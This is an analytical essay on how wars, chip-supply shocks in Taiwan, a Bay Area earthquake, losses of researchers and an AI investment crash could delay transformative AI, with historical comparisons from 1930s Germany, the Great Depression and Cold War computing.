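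Revenue is an imperfect measure of chip output because it also rises with prices. The problem is worse for Samsung, which forecast third-quarter operating profit more than 780% higher than a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026). Profit can't grow that much through volume alone, and a shortage of memory chips would push prices up. The forecast makes a serious interruption at Samsung unlikely, but it doesn't show how many chips the company made.

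Investment plans are better evidence of what the industry expects. In April TSMC planned to spend close to $56 billion in 2026. In July, on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), it raised the figure to between $60 billion and $64 billion and said it foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion. It also raised its forecast of revenue growth for the year from above 30% to slightly above 40%. On both the April and July calls, managers said that their customers' customers, mainly cloud companies, were still sending very strong signals about demand.

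Epoch AI was therefore right about chip production, even though gas prices rose much further after it made the forecast. Chip sales are a poor test of its other judgements, because a cancelled data centre in Europe might not affect Nvidia's orders for a year or more, and an AI company that raises less money in the Gulf can still buy chips if it finds other investors. The results also don't show what would have happened in peacetime. TSMC could not meet demand for chips even during the war, so its factories and machines probably limited output more than gas or helium did.

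### Why Taiwan or Korea would be different

The Iran war shows that AI can withstand losing a large share of an input if the input is cheap relative to the chips, other producers remain, and less profitable industries can go without. Even without Qatar, the world had about three times as much helium as chipmakers use. Many other chipmaking materials probably meet the same conditions, but the chips themselves do not. If Taiwan's supply were lost, AI companies would have far fewer advanced chips than they already want, and they could not immediately make up the shortfall at any price.

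In 2026, SK Hynix and Samsung had to pay extra for American helium, but their factories had power, their engineers came to work, and finished chips could leave by air. A blockade of Taiwan could deprive its fabs of all three. It could also stop shipments of the American helium that replaced Qatari helium in those fabs. A war in Korea would create a similar problem with high-bandwidth memory, most of which comes from SK Hynix and Samsung.

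The Iran war is more informative about how long a blockade might last. Bloomberg Economics thought a real blockade of Taiwan would last much less than a year, and the severe damage to the world economy is one reason to agree. But the Strait of Hormuz carried a fifth of the world's oil, and traffic was still far below normal after nine months, even though the world's strongest navy has been trying to keep it open. A partial closure may be easier to sustain, because oil exporters found ways around it and the pressure to settle weakened. Taiwan's chip exports would be harder to reroute, so the comparison is loose, but a forecaster should give more weight to a blockade lasting many months than seemed reasonable before 2026.

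The war may also have affected the chance of a conflict in East Asia. The United States moved missile interceptors from South Korea to the Middle East, and Manara Magazine suggests that Taiwan and China may now see American security guarantees as less reliable. If so, the war's largest effect on AI could come from a conflict over Taiwan rather than from changes in gas or helium supplies, though there is still little evidence of such a shift.

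## Where laboratories, researchers and data centres are and what losing them would do

The leading AI laboratories are in a handful of cities on three continents, and the largest AI data centres are hundreds of kilometres apart, whereas most leading-edge chip factories are in Taiwan. The world would therefore lose a smaller share of its AI researchers or computing power in a regional disaster than it would lose of its chip production in an attack on Taiwan. A major earthquake near San Francisco is about as likely in any year as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, but it would probably delay AI by only a few weeks. Losing many researchers would be worse. German universities that lost scientists in the 1930s still showed the effects decades later.

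### Laboratories and researchers

| Region | Companies with a main research base there |
|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI |
| London | Google DeepMind |
| Beijing | ByteDance, Moonshot AI, Zhipu |
| Hangzhou | DeepSeek, Alibaba |

The Bay Area matters most because the American companies in the table have their main research offices there, within about an hour's drive of one another. Most of the companies also employ researchers away from their main offices. OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in London, for example, and Google DeepMind has large teams in California. Other important laboratories are near Seattle (Microsoft), in Shenzhen (Tencent) and in Paris (Mistral).

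Researchers are harder to locate than headquarters. The research group MacroPolo traced where researchers who had papers at the 2022 NeurIPS conference worked. It found that 57% of roughly the top 2% of AI researchers worked in the United States, 12% in China and 8% in Britain. Of roughly the top 20%, 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China. China's share has very probably grown since then. The figures probably understate the Bay Area's importance, because the method misses people at companies that publish little, which now include most of the leading American laboratories.

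### Data centres

A company can train a model a thousand kilometres from the people who designed it, so it builds data centres where it can get land and electricity. In late 2025, Epoch AI listed five American sites that it expected to reach about one gigawatt each during 2026, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Construction dates often slip, but the list shows where the largest projects are.

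| Site | Company | Location |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | Amazon, for Anthropic | Indiana |
| Colossus 2 | xAI | Memphis, Tennessee |
| Fairwater | Microsoft | Atlanta, Georgia |
| Prometheus | Meta | New Albany, Ohio |
| Stargate | OpenAI and Oracle | Abilene, Texas |

None of the five is in California, and Abilene and New Carlisle are about 1,500 km apart. Memphis has its own earthquake risk because it is close to the New Madrid fault zone, which produced several very large earthquakes in 1811 and 1812. The US Geological Survey (USGS) has put the chance of a repeat at 7% to 10% over 50 years, or about 0.2% a year.

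Large AI data centres are concentrated in a few countries. In a 2025 dataset, Epoch AI found about 75% of the computing power of large AI clusters in the United States and 15% in China, though the dataset covered only a fraction of the world's total. A few companies also run most of the sites. In October 2025, a software fault in Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia disrupted online services around the world for most of a day without damaging any buildings.

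A gigawatt site full of 2025 chips has the computing power of roughly a million H100s, or about 7% of the world's stock in early 2026. That stock is growing 3.3-fold a year, so if the site were destroyed, the world would replace the lost computing power in about three weeks. But if the site held half of its owner's computing power, the owner would need about seven months to regain it at the same growth rate, unless it could rent chips from someone else.

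### A major earthquake in the Bay Area

USGS's *Earthquake outlook for the San Francisco Bay region 2014–2043* (2016) reports that scientists in 2014 estimated a 72% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more in the region within 30 years. The estimate is now 74%, according to *Odds of major earthquake striking Bay Area in next 30 years increasing* (White, 2026). USGS recalculated it at the request of the San Francisco Chronicle, according to The Inertia. It rose because another decade had passed without a major earthquake, giving stress more time to build up along the faults.

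USGS's *What is the probability that an earthquake will occur in the Los Angeles area or the Bay Area* gives estimates for stronger earthquakes, but those estimates are older than the new calculation. The last two columns below make the simplifying assumption that the yearly rate is constant.

| Magnitude | Within 30 years | Per year | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7 or more | 74% | 4.4% | 20% |
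| 7 or more | 51% | 2.3% | 11% |
| 7.5 or more | 20% | 0.7% | 4% |

If the annual chance of an earthquake of at least magnitude 6.7 is 4.4%, the chance of one happening before transformative AI is about 24% with a median wait for AI of five years, and 39% with a median wait of ten.

The damage would depend on which fault slipped. The Hayward Fault runs along the east side of the bay, through Oakland, and together with the connected Rodgers Creek Fault it has a 34.3% chance of a major earthquake within 30 years. The San Andreas Fault has a lower chance, 25.5%, but runs down the peninsula between San Francisco and Silicon Valley, much closer to most of the AI companies.

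*Labor market risks of a magnitude 7.2 earthquake in the San Francisco Bay Area* (Chung, 2025), written for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, compares two faults by placing the region's workplaces on maps of the shaking that USGS would expect from an earthquake on each.

| Share of the nine-county Bay Area | Hayward Fault | San Andreas Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs where shaking is at least very strong | 44.7% | 61.9% |
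| Wages from those jobs | 54.1% | 75.5% |
| Jobs where shaking is severe or worse | 8.8% | 13.7% |
| Wages from those jobs | 5.2% | 17.0% |

The San Andreas earthquake would affect a larger share of wages than of jobs because it would hit more of the high-paying firms. But very strong shaking does negligible damage to well-built modern offices, so most of these workplaces would probably be usable once power and water returned. Chung also notes that the figures count remote workers as if they were at the office, and technology companies have many remote workers.

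A large earthquake in the San Francisco Bay Area would kill few researchers. USGS's *The HayWired earthquake scenario* (2021) models a magnitude 7 earthquake on the Hayward Fault and estimates that shaking alone would kill 800 people and injure 16,000. That is roughly one death per 10,000 residents, so if 10,000 people worked on AI in the region, about one would die on average, though fires would add to the toll. Property damage and direct business interruption would cost more than $82 billion. *Economic Consequences of the HayWired Earthquake Scenario* (2022) estimates that the region would lose $44.2 billion of output in the first six months, mostly because of damage to buildings and their contents.

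AI companies would first lose communications and electricity. The Los Angeles Times article *Major California earthquake would knock out cell service, communications, study finds* (2021) reports that networks in Alameda County, which includes Oakland, could meet only 7% of demand for calls and data just after the earthquake. A USGS fact sheet attributes more of the equipment failures to power cuts than to physical damage. Backup power lasts for hours or a few days, and shortages of fuel and workers could delay repairs for days to weeks. Some local data centres also stand on wet, loose ground that can behave like a liquid when shaken, and repeated aftershocks could damage them further.

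The models would survive. A model with a trillion weights (the numbers that training adjusts), at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on one ordinary hard disk. Companies keep copies wherever they run the model for customers, and most of those data centres are outside the region. Code and experimental records are also mostly on remote servers. Employees could work from other offices or borrowed homes, as many did during COVID-19, but first they would have to find safe housing and look after their families.

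Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how long a Bay Area earthquake would delay AI. As a rough estimate, if the Bay Area does half of the world's frontier research and an earthquake halves its output for three months, the world loses about three weeks of progress. A magnitude 7.4 rupture of the Hayward and Rodgers Creek faults together might double that. The magnitude 6.9 earthquake of 1989 killed 63 people and closed the Bay Bridge for a month but did no lasting harm to Silicon Valley, though its epicentre was nearly 100 km south of San Francisco.

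### Losing people compared with losing buildings

The best evidence on whether research depends more on people or on buildings comes from Germany and Austria. In 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish scholars and political opponents from German universities, and it did the same in Austria after annexing it in 1938. During the war, Allied bombs destroyed many university buildings. Neither shock singled out departments that were already in decline, because officials chose whom to dismiss by ancestry and politics, and bomber crews could rarely aim at a particular laboratory.

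*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) separates the effect of losing scientists from the effect of losing buildings by following physics, chemistry and mathematics departments from the 1920s to 1980. Some had lost many scientists, others had lost buildings, and some had lost neither. If departments with more dismissals fell further behind the rest, and began to do so only after 1933, the dismissals are the likely cause.

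Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, while losing 10% of its buildings and equipment reduced it by 0.05. A standard deviation measures how widely departments differ in output. If output followed a bell curve, a department in the middle of the ranking would fall below about 58% of the others after the first loss, or about 52% after the second.

Bombed departments had recovered by the 1960s, but the departments that had lost scientists were still less productive in 1980. Losing leading scientists did particular damage, and other studies by Waldinger suggest why. Leading scientists attract good colleagues and train doctoral students, but they don't seem to make the existing members of their department more productive. When leading scientists leave, the department hires weaker researchers, who then choose and train the next generation.

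These results are about departments, and most of the dismissed scientists kept working elsewhere. Many moved to Britain or the United States, where they continued their research and drew other people into their fields. World science therefore lost much less than German science did. Similarly, if AI researchers moved from San Francisco to London after a disaster, AI research worldwide would lose much less than San Francisco would. A disaster that killed the researchers would have different effects, and the German data provide little evidence about them.

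### Losing contact with foreign research

A war can also cut researchers off from other people's results, even if they survive and keep working. The First World War divided scientists into an Allied camp and a Central camp led by Germany. Foreign journals arrived late, organisers cancelled international conferences, and after the war Allied scientists boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues for years.

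Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger measured the effects in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018), using university directories and papers from 160 leading journals. After 1914, the share of citations that went to recent work from the opposing camp fell by about 85% relative to the share that went to domestic work. Citations to the enemy's prewar papers did not fall in the same way, so scientists probably cited less of the new work because they had not seen it, not out of hostility.

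Iaria and colleagues studied how the separation affected research by comparing fields that had depended on the other camp with fields that had not. Before the war, 32% of citations to the most important research in American biochemistry went to the opposing camp, mostly to Germany, compared with 6% in American biology. After 1914, the biochemists published 33% fewer papers a year relative to the biologists, and this relative loss lasted until at least 1930, when the data end. Researchers in the affected fields also produced less work that earned Nobel nominations and introduced fewer new terms that later appeared in patents.

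The output of scientists who had relied on the top 1% of foreign papers fell about twice as much as that of scientists who had relied on the top 3%. The most productive scientists also had a larger drop in the number of papers they published than their less productive colleagues.

Because mobilisation and wartime disruption could explain part of the result, Iaria and colleagues compared scientists within the same field, camp and year, and the effect remained. They also checked obituaries and found that scientists who relied on foreign work had not died at a higher rate. Scientific output fell in general during the war, but the 33% is a relative loss, so it leaves out whatever harmed biochemists and biologists equally.

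### How far the findings apply to AI

Equipment matters much more in AI than it did in German physics in the 1930s. In 2024 OpenAI probably spent several times as much on computing for research and training as on its researchers' pay. Waldinger's finding that losing buildings had a small effect is therefore a good guide to what losing offices would do, but not to the effect of losing data centres or chip supply.

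Ideas in AI also spread fast. Researchers post papers online within days of finishing them, move between companies and study models that other laboratories release for anyone to download. Postal delays would no longer keep American and Chinese researchers from learning of each other's work. But the leading American companies keep many of their methods secret, so if the inventors of some techniques died, the rest of the world would have no published record to work from.

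Rivals would limit the damage. Suppose a disaster destroyed the leading laboratories when they were D years from transformative AI, and the best surviving laboratory was g years behind. If the survivor then advanced at a fraction s of the leaders' former pace, the delay would be

(D + g) / s − D.

The next table assumes that the survivor is six months behind. A pace of 67% corresponds to the loss among American biochemists, if papers are a fair measure of progress.

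| Time remaining before the disaster | Survivor keeps the full pace | 80% of the pace | 67% of the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.5 years | 0.9 years | 1.3 years |
| 3 years | 0.5 years | 1.4 years | 2.3 years |
| 10 years | 0.5 years | 3.1 years | 5.8 years |

The gap between laboratories therefore matters less than whether the surviving ones can progress as quickly without the leaders' ideas. The figures in the bottom row are probably too high, because over ten years the survivors could hire and train more people, and they would inherit the chips and investors that had supported their rivals. The departments Waldinger studied failed to recover partly because good scientists had better places to go, but after such a loss the best surviving laboratories would be the best places left.

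A war between the United States and China would be a closer parallel to the Nazi dismissals. MacroPolo found that, among the top 20% of AI researchers, 38% of those working at American institutions had taken their first degree in China, slightly more than had taken it in the United States. In a war over Taiwan, American companies or the government might bar many of the Chinese-educated researchers from sensitive work, and others might leave. If half of them stopped working in the United States, the country would lose 19% of its top researchers. If Waldinger's estimate scales linearly, research output would fall by about 0.4 standard deviations, which would put an average institution below two-thirds of its peers. American laboratories could lose much of their lead without any attack on the Bay Area, while Chinese laboratories gained some of the researchers.

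### AI systems as replacements for researchers

AI systems now write much of the code at AI companies, run experiments and help analyse the results. If a disaster killed or scattered many researchers, the survivors could hand more work to these systems, an option scientists did not have in 1914 or 1933.

How much this would help depends on which tasks people still do. If AI systems already do everything they can, the remaining human tasks are exactly the ones that no AI can take over, and losing half the people would halve the work done on them. But if the survivors spend part of their time on tasks that an AI could handle adequately, they can stop doing them. Let x be the share of researchers lost and b the share of the survivors' time that AI could free. The amount of essential human work, compared with before, is then

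(1 − x) / (1 − b).

If half the researchers are lost and AI frees 40% of the survivors' time, essential work falls to 83% of its old level instead of 50%. If AI frees only 10%, it falls to 56%. The formula treats researchers as interchangeable, so it overestimates the remaining work if the dead include the few people who knew how to run the largest training runs.

AI systems may also preserve some of what the lost researchers knew. When an AI does much of the programming, its instructions, failed attempts and test results remain in the company's records, where another AI can search them. These records contain more of a laboratory's practical knowledge than published papers do, but they leave out much of the judgement needed to choose experiments or notice that a result looks wrong.

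Replacing lost researchers with AI requires working data centres and access to a capable model. Both would probably be available after an earthquake in San Francisco. If a company collapsed along with its laboratory, other developers might have no legal or technical access to its best model and would have to use their own or one that anyone can download. A disaster that destroyed data centres as well as laboratories would remove both the researchers and the AI that could replace them.

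## What a depression or a collapse of investment would do

A financial crash could slow AI because developers now rely on hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on new equipment every year. If that spending fell by half for three years, transformative AI would probably arrive six months to two years later. Depressions like that of the 1930s are rare. A crash confined to technology is more likely, and by late 2026 many investors feared one.

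### The bill for 2026

Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year, but a dollar buys only perhaps 40% more computing power each year. Developers have made up most of the difference by spending more. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) lists what the four largest spenders expect to invest in buildings and equipment this year:

| Company | Forecast in January 2026 | Forecast in October 2026 |
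|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

The total has nearly tripled in two years, according to Chang's *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (2026). Not all of it goes to AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses. Parekh's newsletter *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (2026) puts AI investment at 3.6% of American output, compared with peaks of 2.2% for railways and 1.1% for the internet and telecoms.

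Until recently, the largest companies could pay for this from their own earnings. In the first nine months of 2026, these four and Oracle generated $542.9 billion in cash from their operations but spent $556.9 billion on capital investment (Murugaboopathy, 2026, *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years*). This was the first time that spending had exceeded operating cash in data going back to 2011. The companies also paid shareholders $50.6 billion, so they needed about $65 billion from reserves, borrowing or share sales.

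The gap is growing. In their most recent quarter, the five companies spent $230.4 billion, $31.8 billion more than their operations generated, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). Cash from operations therefore covered about 86% of the spending, and only Microsoft generated enough to cover all of its own spending. Meta has announced plans to sell up to $97.5 billion of shares, according to Globes's *הנתון שמסביר מה מבהיל כל כך את וול סטריט* (2026).

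Smaller companies rely much more on outside money. AI-related borrowers issued over $500 billion of debt in 2026, of which the large cloud companies issued $279 billion, according to CNA's *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth*. Most of the other borrowers were building data centres or renting out AI chips. Companies that specialise in renting out chips, such as CoreWeave, are called neoclouds.

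Some obligations don't appear as debt. A technology company can have a separate firm borrow money for a data centre, then lease the building or guarantee the loan. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), calls this "shadow borrowing". The European Central Bank counts more than $4 trillion of AI commitments outside technology companies' balance sheets, according to *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026). These commitments usually run for many years, so the total can't be added to a single year's spending.

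AI developers also get money from their own suppliers. OpenAI has promised vendors about $1.15 trillion over a decade and raised more than $170 billion from investors, including $30 billion from Nvidia and $50 billion from Amazon, according to *The economics of the AI boom*, a personal research page. If chip sales fell, Nvidia would have less to invest in the companies that buy its chips, which could reduce sales further. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that this circular financing makes the real demand for AI hard to judge.

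### Which money would go first

Investors began to pull back in the autumn of 2026, which gives some idea of the order in which funding would disappear. CNA's figures are three-month changes in the extra interest that lenders demand over very safe bonds.

| Borrower | Median rise in extra interest, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 0.15 |
| Chipmakers | 0.30 |
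| Data-centre projects | 1.18 |
| Oracle | 1.78 |
| CoreWeave | 5.57 |

CoreWeave's bonds yielded around 17.5%, too much for it to keep borrowing by selling bonds. It still expected to pay only 7% to 7.5% on a loan secured by its Nvidia chips. By contrast, when Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds, investors placed orders for about $115 billion, according to Globes.

A crisis would therefore probably stop unfinished data centres and neoclouds first, then AI developers that lose money and need new investors. The four richest companies could keep building for longest, though they have already cut most of the share buybacks that they could have cut to save cash in a crisis. They are vulnerable too. The cost of insuring Alphabet's debt against default reached a record in November, according to Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*.

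So far, share prices have fallen much further than spending. On 25 November the Nasdaq-100, an index dominated by technology companies, was briefly 20% below its October record, and an index of chip companies was 43% below its June peak (CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026)). Yet Nvidia had just reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier. The spending forecasts date from October, before the worst of the fall. In a November survey cited by PYMNTS, 52% of fund managers expected at least one large cloud company to announce a spending cut within six months.

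*The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) argues that AI can thrive even if many of the companies financing it falter. That is plausible for existing models, which cost far less to run than to replace with much larger ones. It is less convincing for frontier training, which needs a larger budget nearly every year.

### How often depressions happen

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate a 5% chance that a depression derails transformative AI by 2043. They suppose that depressions occur once every 200 years, which gives about a 10% chance of one in 20 years, and that half of them would cause a long enough delay. They present the 200-year figure as a hypothetical, not as a count of past depressions.

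The United States has had one undisputed depression of the most severe kind since about 1870, when reasonably good economic data begin. With one event in about 150 years, the estimated rate is 0.7% a year, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.02% to 3.7%. Over 20 years, that range implies a chance of between 0.3% and about 50%. Economic policy has also changed a great deal. Central banks now lend to troubled banks much more readily than in 1931, but governments have larger debts.

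Counting more countries gives more data, but it measures the average risk to a single country. The economists Robert Barro and José Ursúa found that countries had about a 3.5% chance a year of entering a slump that cut output or consumption by at least 10%. A slump in one smaller country would have little effect on AI. Many of those slumps also came with the world wars, so this rate overlaps with the risk of war.

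Investment in a new technology can collapse without a depression. Railway investment crashed in Britain in the 1840s and in the United States in 1873, and telecoms investment crashed after 2000. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, January 2026) judged the risks to the wider economy moderate, but said that the boom depended on AI companies meeting high expectations for earnings. By July another BIS economist, Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul, was warning that "the larger the boom, the deeper the eventual bust" (PYMNTS's *BIS Warns That AI Debt Could Turn Boom to Bust*). In ordinary times, a few per cent a year seems a reasonable guess for the chance that AI investment halves, and the chance was surely higher in late 2026.

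How much the risk of a crash should change an AI forecast depends on the cause of the crash. If investors leave because AI systems have stopped improving, the crash is partly a result of slow progress, which the forecaster may already have allowed for. A crash caused by a war or rising interest rates would add to any delay already in the forecast.

### Innovation in the Great Depression

American patent applications fell from about 90,000 in 1930 to about 57,000 in 1933. Yet the economic historian Alexander Field argues that the 1930s were the most technologically progressive decade of the century, because productivity grew so much between 1929 and 1941. Two studies of bank failures help explain how patent applications could fall in a decade of such progress.

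Independent inventors produced around 70% of American patents in the 1920s. *Financial Disruptions and the Organization of Innovation* (Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti, 2022) compares how their patenting changed in counties where many banks had closed and in less affected counties of the same state. Their patenting fell 13% more in the harder-hit counties, and the difference persisted for 70 years. Young and inexperienced inventors were affected most.

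Large firms in the same counties patented relatively more, partly because they hired the kind of inventor who could no longer work alone. The lost patents were mostly of lower quality. An earlier version of the paper, *Crisis Innovation*, found no observable change in how many later patents cited the counties' inventions. Babina and colleagues got similar results with other measures of lost access to capital, but not with unemployment or retail sales, so a lack of funding probably held inventors back more than a lack of customers.

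Nanda and Nicholas (2014), in *Did Bank Distress Stifle Innovation During the Great Depression?*, followed companies with research laboratories from 1920 to 1938. After the bank failures, patents by private companies fell by 27% relative to those of publicly traded companies, and citations to their patents fell by 45%. Private companies also shifted towards safer, more incremental work. These differences could instead have arisen because smaller firms lost more sales.

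Nanda and Nicholas therefore also compared publicly traded companies in counties with many bank failures to companies in the same industries in counties with few. The damage was largely confined to industries that depended heavily on outside finance. Many of the most active companies were in safer counties or needed little outside money, so the overall effect on publicly traded companies was weak. Even the worst-hit companies had begun to catch up by the end of the decade.

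Neither study refutes Field, because both measure relative losses. A fall in patenting that was equal everywhere would not appear in their results, and a move of inventors from one employer to another could look like a loss. But Field relies on productivity, which is a poor guide to how much research people were doing at the time because it can also rise when companies adopt inventions from the previous decade or when inefficient factories close.

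The 1930s are only partly reassuring about how AI would fare in a depression. Researchers at bankrupt AI companies could move to Microsoft or Google, much as independent inventors moved into large firms then. But frontier AI is the kind of capital-intensive work that suffered most. AI companies everywhere also borrow from much the same investors, whereas bank failures in the 1930s were local.

### The dot-com crash and 2008

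The Nasdaq lost 78% of its value between March 2000 and October 2002. Worldwide chip sales fell by 32% in 2001, from $204 billion to $139 billion, and took until 2004 to recover. But the combined speed of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers rose almost sixfold between June 2000 and June 2003, about its usual pace. Governments paid for many of the largest machines, so those machines depended less on the stock market.

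Some research moved to other institutions. Yann LeCun, who had developed neural networks at AT&T that read handwritten cheques, left in 2002 as the company cut back its laboratories, and joined New York University the next year. Neural networks were unfashionable anyway, so it's hard to say whether the crash slowed research on them.

After the 2008 financial crisis, chip sales fell by only 9% in 2009 and then rose by 32% in 2010. Nvidia's annual revenue fell from $4.1 billion to $3.3 billion over two years, but the company increased its research budget from about $690 million to $910 million. TSMC raised its capital spending from $1.9 billion in 2008 to $5.9 billion in 2010. In 2012, researchers in Toronto used two Nvidia gaming cards released in 2010 to train AlexNet, the image-recognition system that set off the modern boom in neural networks.

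Supercomputer progress slowed this time. The machines' combined speed had roughly quadrupled in the two years to June 2008 but grew only 2.8-fold in the next two. Mezzanotti and Simcoe, in *Financial Frictions and Innovation Investment*, used US Census data to study a wider range of companies. They found that companies that needed more refinancing during the crisis cut research and development more. These companies made almost all the cuts in basic and applied research and left product development essentially unchanged. AI companies under similar pressure might keep improving their current products while dropping riskier work on new methods.

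Both crises are weak evidence of how a similar crisis would affect AI today. In 2009, a few researchers with cheap hardware could make important advances, and computing power grew mainly because chips improved. A leading developer now needs a budget that only a very large company or many outside investors can supply.

### If spending fell by half

Chips bought in the past year provide about 70% of today's AI computing power. Suppose spending on AI chips falls to half its 2026 level for three years, while each dollar buys 40% more computing power every year. Total computing power would then grow to 3.1 times its present level, instead of 36 times under the old trend. This shortfall can be converted into a delay using the same method as for the loss of Taiwan's factories.

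| Spending for three years | Stock of AI computing power afterwards | Delay compared with the old trend | If algorithmic progress also halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at its 2026 level | 5.3 times today's | 0.8 years | 1.6 years |
| Falls by half | 3.1 times | 1.1 years | 1.8 years |
| Falls by 80% | 1.9 times | 1.3 years | 2.0 years |
| Stops | unchanged | 1.6 years | 2.3 years |

Most of the delay comes from the lost growth in spending, not from the fall itself. But the old trend is an unrealistic baseline, because continuing it for three years would require about 13 times the present spending, or over $9 trillion a year from the four largest companies alone. Croucher reports that the European Central Bank cites forecasts of about $5.5 trillion in total by 2030. If spending would otherwise have averaged 1.5 times its 2026 level, a fall by half would delay AI by only about six months,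 or 1.4 years if algorithmic progress also halved.

The table holds chip prices constant, but they would almost certainly fall in a crash. Nvidia could cut its prices by nearly half and still cover its costs. If it did, half the spending would buy almost as many chips as before. Creditors of a failed neocloud would also rather rent out its chips cheaply than leave them idle. But low prices would lead chipmakers to cancel new fabs, which they could not replace quickly when demand returned.

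Governments could replace some of the money, especially if they feared that a rival would pull ahead. If investment by the four largest companies fell by half, the gap would be more than $360 billion a year, about nine times the total the CHIPS Act set aside for manufacturing grants. No government is likely to fill all of it, and Gulf investors could cover only a small part. But a government that wanted to keep frontier research going could pay for one or two developers' largest training runs and let the rest of the industry shrink.

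## When wars and crises speed up computing and AI

Wars and arms races sped up early computing because governments paid for machines and chips that had few other buyers. A crisis could speed up AI much less today, since four American companies already invest about three times as much as a national AI project on the scale of the Apollo programme would cost. Putting America's AI chips under one organisation might bring transformative AI forward by about six months. A war that stopped chip production in Taiwan would probably delay it by more than that.

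### Colossus and ENIAC

In Britain, the Post Office engineer Tommy Flowers designed Colossus to help break the cipher that German commanders used for their most important messages. The first machine started work at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, in February 1944, and ten were running by the end of the war. Colossus was electronic and digital, but it could do only one kind of job. It had little direct influence on later computers because the British government kept it secret until the 1970s. The codebreakers kept two of the machines, although Haddad (2026) writes in *Funding the future* that Britain destroyed the machines in 1945. Other engineers could not learn from those two either. A few people took their experience with them, including the mathematician Max Newman, who started a computing laboratory in Manchester.

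The US Army agreed in 1943 to pay for ENIAC, a room-sized machine at the University of Pennsylvania that would calculate firing tables for artillery. It had about 18,000 vacuum tubes and cost nearly $500,000, over three times the first estimate. ENIAC was ready only in late 1945, after the war, and its first job was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb. The Army announced it a few months later, and its designers left to found a company. Their first three Univac computers went to the Census Bureau and the Air Force, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of American government support for computing.

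### The Korean War and SAGE

In 1950 the American government was spending only $15 million to $20 million a year on computing. The Korean War began that June, and IBM, which mostly made punched-card equipment, looked for ways to help the military. It developed the IBM 701, which it called the Defense Calculator, partly because the nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore would each buy at least one. It made 19 of them, mostly for government bodies and aircraft companies, and learned to manufacture electronic computers in series. Federal contracts paid for more than half of IBM's research and development during the 1950s.

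The most expensive project began as a flight simulator, which the US Navy started at MIT in 1944. The engineer Jay Forrester turned it into Whirlwind, the first general-purpose digital computer that could respond to events as they happened. He had planned to spend $875,000 over two years. By 1949 Whirlwind took up nearly 65% of the Office of Naval Research's mathematics budget, and the Navy planned to cut its annual funding from $1.15 million to $250,000 in 1951. But the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in 1949, and the Air Force wanted a system that could track Soviet bombers. The Air Force kept Whirlwind going and eventually spent $13.8 million on it, compared with the Navy's $3.6 million.

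The resulting air-defence system, SAGE, cost between $8 billion and $12 billion. Radar stations sent data over telephone lines to 23 centres, each with two computers, one of them on standby. The first centre opened in 1958 and the last in 1963, by which time the Pentagon feared missiles more than bombers. SAGE was therefore out of date as a defence by the time the Air Force finished it, but it helped the computer industry a great deal. Its magnetic-core memory remained standard until 1973. IBM earned over $500 million from 56 SAGE computers and reused some of the technology in an airline reservation system. The organisation that wrote the software had trained more than 10,000 people by 1963, and 6,000 of them had moved to other employers. The National Research Council concludes that systems like SAGE gave early mainframe computers a significant boost.

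### Minuteman, Apollo and Sputnik

An integrated circuit combines several transistors on one piece of silicon. Engineers at Texas Instruments and Fairchild invented it in 1958 and 1959, but the first circuits cost far more than separate components. In 1962 NASA chose Fairchild's circuits for the computer that would guide Apollo spacecraft to the Moon, and the Air Force soon chose integrated circuits for its Minuteman II missile. The researcher Slomovic, quoted in FedTech (2018), credits these two decisions with moving the circuits into large-scale production.

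Apollo probably bought about 60% of American-made integrated circuits for only a year or two around 1963. A popular claim, which FedTech (2019) takes from the Wall Street Journal, is that it bought a million or more circuits, about 60% of American production, between 1962 and 1967. That share can't be right for the whole period, because American companies were making tens of millions of circuits a year by the end of it. The Computer History Museum's *1962* puts the guidance computer's needs at 200,000 circuits for $20 to $30 each, or $4 million to $6 million in all, and says Minuteman had become the largest buyer by 1965.

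The federal government bought most of the early integrated circuits. FAB's *Foundations*, an online book and not a strong source, puts the federal share of purchases at nearly 100% in 1962, 72% in 1965 and 42% in 1972. These orders gave manufacturers the practice they needed. As they made more circuits, a smaller share were faulty, and the average price fell from about $50 in 1962 to under $3 in 1968. Makers of ordinary computers and calculators could then afford them.

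The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957 alarmed the American government, which founded the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) the next year to prevent further technological surprises. ARPA soon lost most of its space work to NASA. In 1962 it set up an office for computing research under the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who wanted people and computers to solve problems together. The office's budget grew from $9 million in 1962 to $23 million in 1970. It gave universities large multi-year grants and gave researchers a lot of freedom in how they used them.

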